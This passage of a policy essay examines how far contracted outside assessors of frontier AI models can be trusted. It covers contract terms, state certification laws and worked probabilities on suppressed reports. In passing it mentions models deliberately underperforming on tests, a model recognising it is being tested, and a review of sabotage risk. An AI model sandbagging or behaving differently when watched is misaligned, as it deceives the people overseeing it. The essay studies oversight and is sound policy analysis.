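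A report to government could leak or lead officials to act on a false alarm. The parties can reduce these risks by naming the receiving body, setting a threshold such as an imminent threat to safety or a likely breach of the law, and agreeing on a secure way to send the evidence. The developer should normally get a copy at the same time so that it can correct mistakes. Anthropic let Casagrande brief officials freely in 2023, so at least one developer has accepted this kind of disclosure. The contract should also preserve individual employees' whistleblowing rights, whatever their organisation decides.

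The last essential term is a fixed minimum of access. It should specify:

- which versions the assessor will receive, including one without safeguards and the one the developer expects to launch
- how many days it will have with each, and how many requests it can make
- how soon the developer must tell it about changes to the model
- whether it can repeat the important tests on the released version

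Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so promising an assessor three weeks with the final version could delay a launch. To avoid this, the contract can let the developer release the model even if the assessor has had less than the promised three weeks, but allow the assessor to say which conclusions it couldn't reach. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a developer can't improve its result by withholding access.

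The assessor also needs a way to request more access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits. A contract can make such extensions less dependent on the developer's goodwill by requiring it to give a reason for each refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise an assessment around verifying or disproving a developer's particular safety claims, which also makes it easier to judge what access is necessary. For example, an assessor asked to check that "the launch version refuses high-risk biology requests" needs access to the launch version.

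The contract should include a promise from the developer not to take legal action over testing within the agreed scope, because a biological tester has to ask a model for things that would get an ordinary customer banned. It should also set a cooling-off period before evaluators can join the developer or a competitor. This would reduce the conflict of interest that AEF-1's checklist leaves out, though it would make recruitment harder in a field that is already short of people. Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on prior ties would be impractical for the same reason, and put more weight on disclosing and managing them. That is a reasonable compromise, provided evaluators also disclose discussions about future jobs.

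### Certifying assessors by law

A developer can refuse all of these terms and look for a less demanding assessor. Some states have therefore begun to write laws about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would be licensed to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws as of October 2026.

Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, takes the most cautious approach. It directs the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be a feasible and useful way to govern AI, but it doesn't certify any. Connecticut went further in May with a pilot that lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

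In September, California passed SB 813, the first framework for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). To apply, an organisation must show a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law doesn't require developers to use an IVO. A biosecurity firm could earn the designation and still depend on developers for invitations to test, access to unreleased models and permission to publish.

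Illinois will require yearly audits, but these check compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore confirm, without running any biological tests, that a developer had described its approach to outside testing. At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have government-licensed IVOs assess the largest developers every six months. A separate discussion draft would have licensed IVOs audit frontier models equally often, and would protect the IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

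Certification would work better if it covered specialist knowledge and contract terms. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one institution both accredit and fund evaluators. Either body could refuse to recognise an assessment if the developer had an unlimited veto over the report, so developers would gain nothing by looking for a more obedient assessor.

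SecureBio wants developers that submit to testing to receive some protection from liability. If a test finds a serious weakness and someone later exploits it, the report could become evidence that the developer knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning the test. Connecticut's law already offers mild protection by letting companies that pass verification obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

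However, if a favourable report protected developers from lawsuits, it could be worth far more to them than the fee for producing it, which would give them a stronger reason to press for one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A safer rule would reward the developer for submitting to the test, whatever the result. It might stop a plaintiff from using the report alone as proof of negligence, but only if the developer had given full access, allowed publication and acted on serious findings.

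### SecureBio, Deloitte and METR

The public evidence supports only a rough comparison of these assessors. It is most limited for Deloitte, because OpenAI's recent system cards describe only Gryphon's questions and no assessment run by Deloitte. Gryphon's role in the GPT-4 trial would rate higher, but it isn't evidence of the terms Deloitte accepts now.

METR is rated "weak" on freedom from developers' cuts partly because it disclosed what those developers could do. SecureBio's rating of "not disclosed" is no better, since its contracts may be stronger or weaker than METR's.

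| Criterion | SecureBio | Deloitte, including Gryphon | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model itself | Strong, in biology | Weak for OpenAI's 2026 scores, which OpenAI produced using Gryphon's questions | Strong, but mainly on other risks |
| Takes no money from developers | Partial: accepts costs for some assessments, and its other division has an OpenAI Foundation grant | Unclear | Strong on payments, though it uses free model access |
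| Can publish without a developer's cuts | Not disclosed: it has a public rule, but not a public contract | Not applicable to a set of questions | Weak: OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol report, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from its review |
| Explains its publication terms | Partial: general principles only | Not applicable to a set of questions | Strong: describes the developer's rights in its reports |
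| Says what the developer's review changed | Partial: promises to state the effect of redactions, but its GPT-5.6 Sol summary, which predates the promise, doesn't mention a review | Not applicable to a set of questions | Strong: reports whether the review affected its conclusions |

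## Deciding how much a contracted assessor's statement proves

Few assessors have all the contract terms recommended above, so readers mostly have to judge statements that assessors made under weaker ones. A sentence such as "outside experts tested the model and agreed that it was safe to release" sounds like one fact, but it makes four claims:

- The test took place.
- The published result matches what the assessor found.
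- The evidence that the public can't see supports the developer's conclusion.
- Nothing important is missing from the published account.

An assessor whose public statements need the developer's approval can often vouch for the test and its result, and sometimes for the withheld evidence, but can rarely vouch that the account is complete.

### What an assessor can confirm under an approval right

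A developer with an approval right can block a statement, but it can't make an honest assessor say something false. A specific statement from an assessor is therefore good evidence even under a restrictive contract. The difficulty is that the developer may have blocked other things the assessor wanted to say.

An assessor can easily confirm that a test took place by giving the dates and naming the version it used, and the developer has little reason to object. If a developer named an organisation that had never tested the model, that organisation would probably have no contract stopping it from denying it had done so.

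An assessor that ran the test can also check the published result against its own records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a summary of an audit with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. Fairness is a better standard than accuracy, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give the wrong impression, as OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 testing did. If the developer has the right to approve the assessor's public statements, the assessor could refuse to sign but might not be free to explain why.

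An assessor has to see withheld evidence to vouch for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns the risk that a model might sabotage people's work, not biology. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages cut from the public version. METR considered the scope of the cuts, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm.

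A virologist could do the same for the two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra. After reading their full report, the virologist could say whether the sentence OpenAI quoted was representative and whether the rest was too dangerous to publish, without revealing any of it.

Even complete access doesn't help if the test measures something other than what the claim is about. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a test is meant to measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. A low score on virology questions supports a claim about the model's ability but not about its safeguards. The developer's final conclusion is usually about risk, which, as NTI points out, no biological evaluation measures directly. An assessor could therefore confirm every score and still disagree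 with the decision to release the model.

Assessors find it hardest to confirm that a report omits nothing important, because they would have to know everything relevant that the developer knows. METR didn't attempt this in its sabotage review. Anthropic had told METR things in private correspondence that were not in the report, and METR says it did not review whether each of them belonged there. METR also could not have judged anything that Anthropic never mentioned to it.

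METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a broader assurance that, except where it notes otherwise, the four participating developers had no additional redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This is useful, but it can only cover information that METR knew about. Auditors in other fields have missed problems for this reason. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis which found that audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers had omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

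Brundage and colleagues would look for omissions by sampling a developer's logs at random, comparing its public and private documents, and giving employees a protected way to report what auditors haven't seen. They propose these checks for the highest assurance levels, which nobody can yet reach.

An approval right adds a further problem because an assessor that finds nothing important missing can say so, but one that finds an important omission may need the developer's permission to mention it.

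### How much a favourable report should reassure readers

A simple calculation shows how much a developer's influence over reports can matter. All its numbers are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows how often developers soften or block reports.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, so a reader starts by putting the chance that any particular one is dangerous at 20%. An assessor tests them all and is right 90% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. It gives 180 of the dangerous models an unfavourable report and clears the other 20. It clears 720 of the 800 safe models and gives the other 80 an unfavourable report.

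| What the reader sees | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A favourable report, with no interference | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| A favourable report, when 30% of unfavourable ones are softened | 74 | 744 | 9% |
| An unfavourable report | 180 | 80 | 69% |

An honest favourable report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2.7%. If pressure from developers turns 30% of unfavourable reports into favourable ones, then out of every 1,000 models assessed, 54 more dangerous models and 24 more safe ones receive favourable reports. The chance of danger after a favourable report is then 9%. Such a report is still evidence of safety, but the remaining risk is more than three times as high. Readers can't tell an honest favourable report from one changed under pressure, because the two could be identical.

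A second favourable report does not fully make up for developers' influence over what assessors report. If two assessors test the same model separately and developers soften 30% of each one's unfavourable reports, two favourable reports lower the chance of danger to 3.8%, and one honest favourable report would lower it further. The 3.8% figure also assumes that the assessors make mistakes independently and that the developer's influence on one is unrelated to its influence on the other. But a developer that softens one critical report probably has the same reason to soften the next.

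A developer can weaken the evidence just as much by limiting the assessor's time, without changing the text. Suppose the report isn't softened, but the assessor has so little time that it catches only 60% of the dangerous models, while still clearing 90% of the safe ones. A favourable report then leaves a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, slightly higher than in the softening example. In its playbook, OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Biological tasks may respond differently, but readers should always consider the time and resources behind a favourable report.

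Specific statements about a developer's review can restore some of the lost value. If such a statement convinced a reader that softening affected 5% of unfavourable reports instead of 30%, the chance of danger after a favourable report would be 3.9%. METR has made several such statements. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

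### What silence means

Readers also have to interpret missing reports. Suppose they know that an assessor tested all 1,000 models, and that developers don't soften any reports but block half of the unfavourable ones. The 130 missing reports concern 90 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. A missing report should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%, just as an unfavourable report would, because only unfavourable reports go missing. If readers understand this, developers gain nothing by blocking reports.

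If half of all reports stay private regardless of their findings, the 500 missing reports cover 100 dangerous models and 400 safe ones. A model without a public report still has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so the missing report is not evidence either way.

Both policies can also apply at once. If half of all reports routinely stay private and developers then block half of the remaining unfavourable ones, 565 reports are missing, and 145 of them concern dangerous models. A missing report then raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 26%. If routine confidentiality covers 90% of reports, that chance rises to just 21%. Developers are still blocking half of the unfavourable reports that would otherwise have come out, but readers can hardly detect it.

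If a developer has a blanket confidentiality policy, outsiders can't tell whether it is selectively suppressing bad reports. The developer may have good reasons for keeping most reports private, but it can't expect outsiders to treat the absence of bad reports as good news.

Withholding a report because it is hazardous, if done honestly, is mild evidence that the model is capable, because safety reasons for secrecy apply more often when a model has produced something dangerous. Readers shouldn't assume that the secrecy hides misconduct.

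Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses them access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already can. Readers can do the same when a report is missing, but only if they know that a test took place and that the assessor would normally have published a report. A developer that can keep the test secret can therefore prevent readers from drawing this inference.

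Anthropic's arrangement with METR for the sabotage review dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic kept a general right to veto the review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used the veto, people would have noticed that the promised review never appeared. A biological assessor that cannot persuade a developer to give up its approval right should at least ask for permission to announce the test when it begins.

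### The case for treating contracted assessors as verifiers

Developers and their industry body argue that contracted assessors can provide checks that nobody else can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways assessors help. They can confirm a developer's work, for example by repeating a test in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold. They can examine the same question using their own methods. They can also bring knowledge the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist can spot a dangerous use that an AI researcher would miss.

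The Forum says that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's full abilities. If readers dismissed everyone who had signed a contract, they would lose much of that small group and its access to unreleased models.

OpenAI also describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company's own staff will find what they expect. It has given several organisations direct access to models' written reasoning, which can reveal a model deliberately underperforming on a test. Someone using the public product might see only a poor score and conclude that the model was weak.

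Assessors also have reputations to protect. Brundage and colleagues, who criticise much of current practice, say that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments. An assessor might help a developer once by hiding a serious finding, but if this came out, its later reports would be worth much less to everyone, including other developers.

Published criticism is the most persuasive part of the case. SecureBio reported that some of GPT-5.5's refusals gave away the answer. In its sabotage review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model's ability to work alone was limited, and METR didn't think this would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had privately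 admitted to methodological problems in one experiment, and said this made it slightly more suspicious of the others.

METR (2026) was more critical in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think the section on automated AI research adequately supported its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. OpenAI also publicises some criticism. Its playbook cites Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test in 52% of samples from one experiment, which makes the model's good behaviour in that experiment less reassuring.

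### The case against

Critics reply that expertise and honesty don't make an assessor independent if the developer controls the conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes many supposedly external assessments as hybrids, in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope, and may be able to veto negative results. These conditions can also favour quick, quantitative tests over slower investigations. In biology, that could mean multiple-choice questions instead of a laboratory trial.

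Ziosi and colleagues draw on Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields such as finance, medicine and food. They conclude that if a company selects and pays its auditor and sets the scope and access, and little follow-up is required, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning one the company carries out on itself.

One example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope, and handled public communication of the results. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. HireVue could therefore advertise that an outsider had audited its software while making it hard for anyone to discuss the findings.

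Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that familiarity and the hope of repeat business make inspectors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. Drivers were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. The Gujarat trial also supports this concern.

Brundage and colleagues add that an assessor may avoid findings or disclosures that could lose it access to the developer's next model. Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't remove that pressure or the developer's right to approve the report. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

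### Where each side's evidence runs out

Contracted assessors have published criticism, which disproves the most extreme objection to their statements, that they can only praise. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while Anthropic held a veto, and Anthropic's review led to only one change, which made a minor point less revealing. SecureBio criticised GPT-5.5 while the OpenAI Foundation's grant was still undecided.

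But readers never see the reports that developers stopped. Ten published critical reports might be all that assessors wrote, or they might be the mildest ten of forty. Criticism is also easier to approve when it doesn't overturn the developer's main conclusion. METR's grading system for the sabotage review included a category for issues serious enough to overturn the report's key conclusion, and METR put nothing in it. That may well be the right judgement, but the review therefore can't show how Anthropic would have responded to a finding that the model was unsafe to release.

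The critics' evidence has gaps too. Most of it comes from other industries, where auditors may have weaker reputations and less discerning readers. The survey by Raji and colleagues also shows that being hired by the company doesn't always disqualify an auditor. In the United States, companies choose and pay the private auditors who check their financial statements, test children's products and certify organic food. But every such scheme in the survey accredited its auditors, and nearly all had specific standards for the audit. Biosecurity assessors have a voluntary standard and, so far, no comparable system of accreditation. Even if there were no known case of a developer suppressing a biological report, that would be weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because successful suppression might leave no public trace.

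The two sides also use "independent" differently. The Frontier Model Forum is mostly concerned with whether assessors think for themselves and choose their own methods. It even accepts that sufficiently independent employees of the developer could carry out some open-ended assessments. Raji and colleagues ask who controls the audit and its results. An assessor who can choose any method but isn't free to publish is a good source on what the model did in its tests, but a poor one on whether the public has heard everything important.

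Ziosi and colleagues treat the lack of genuine independence as a failure to put agreed ideas into practice, not a disagreement about the ideas. The remedies they list include pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish critical findings. Only the right to publish would directly answer the objection about missing reports, and it would still need an exception for dangerous biological details.

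Developers could answer part of the objection now by publishing, each year, how many outside biological assessments they commissioned, how many reports the assessors asked to publish, and how many of those requests the developers approved, delayed or refused. The assessors would have to confirm the figures, and their contracts would have to let them object to false ones. A statement such as "Assessors asked to publish nine of twelve reports, and we approved all nine" would reveal no hazardous biology or trade secrets, and readers would learn more about suppression from it than from another critical report.
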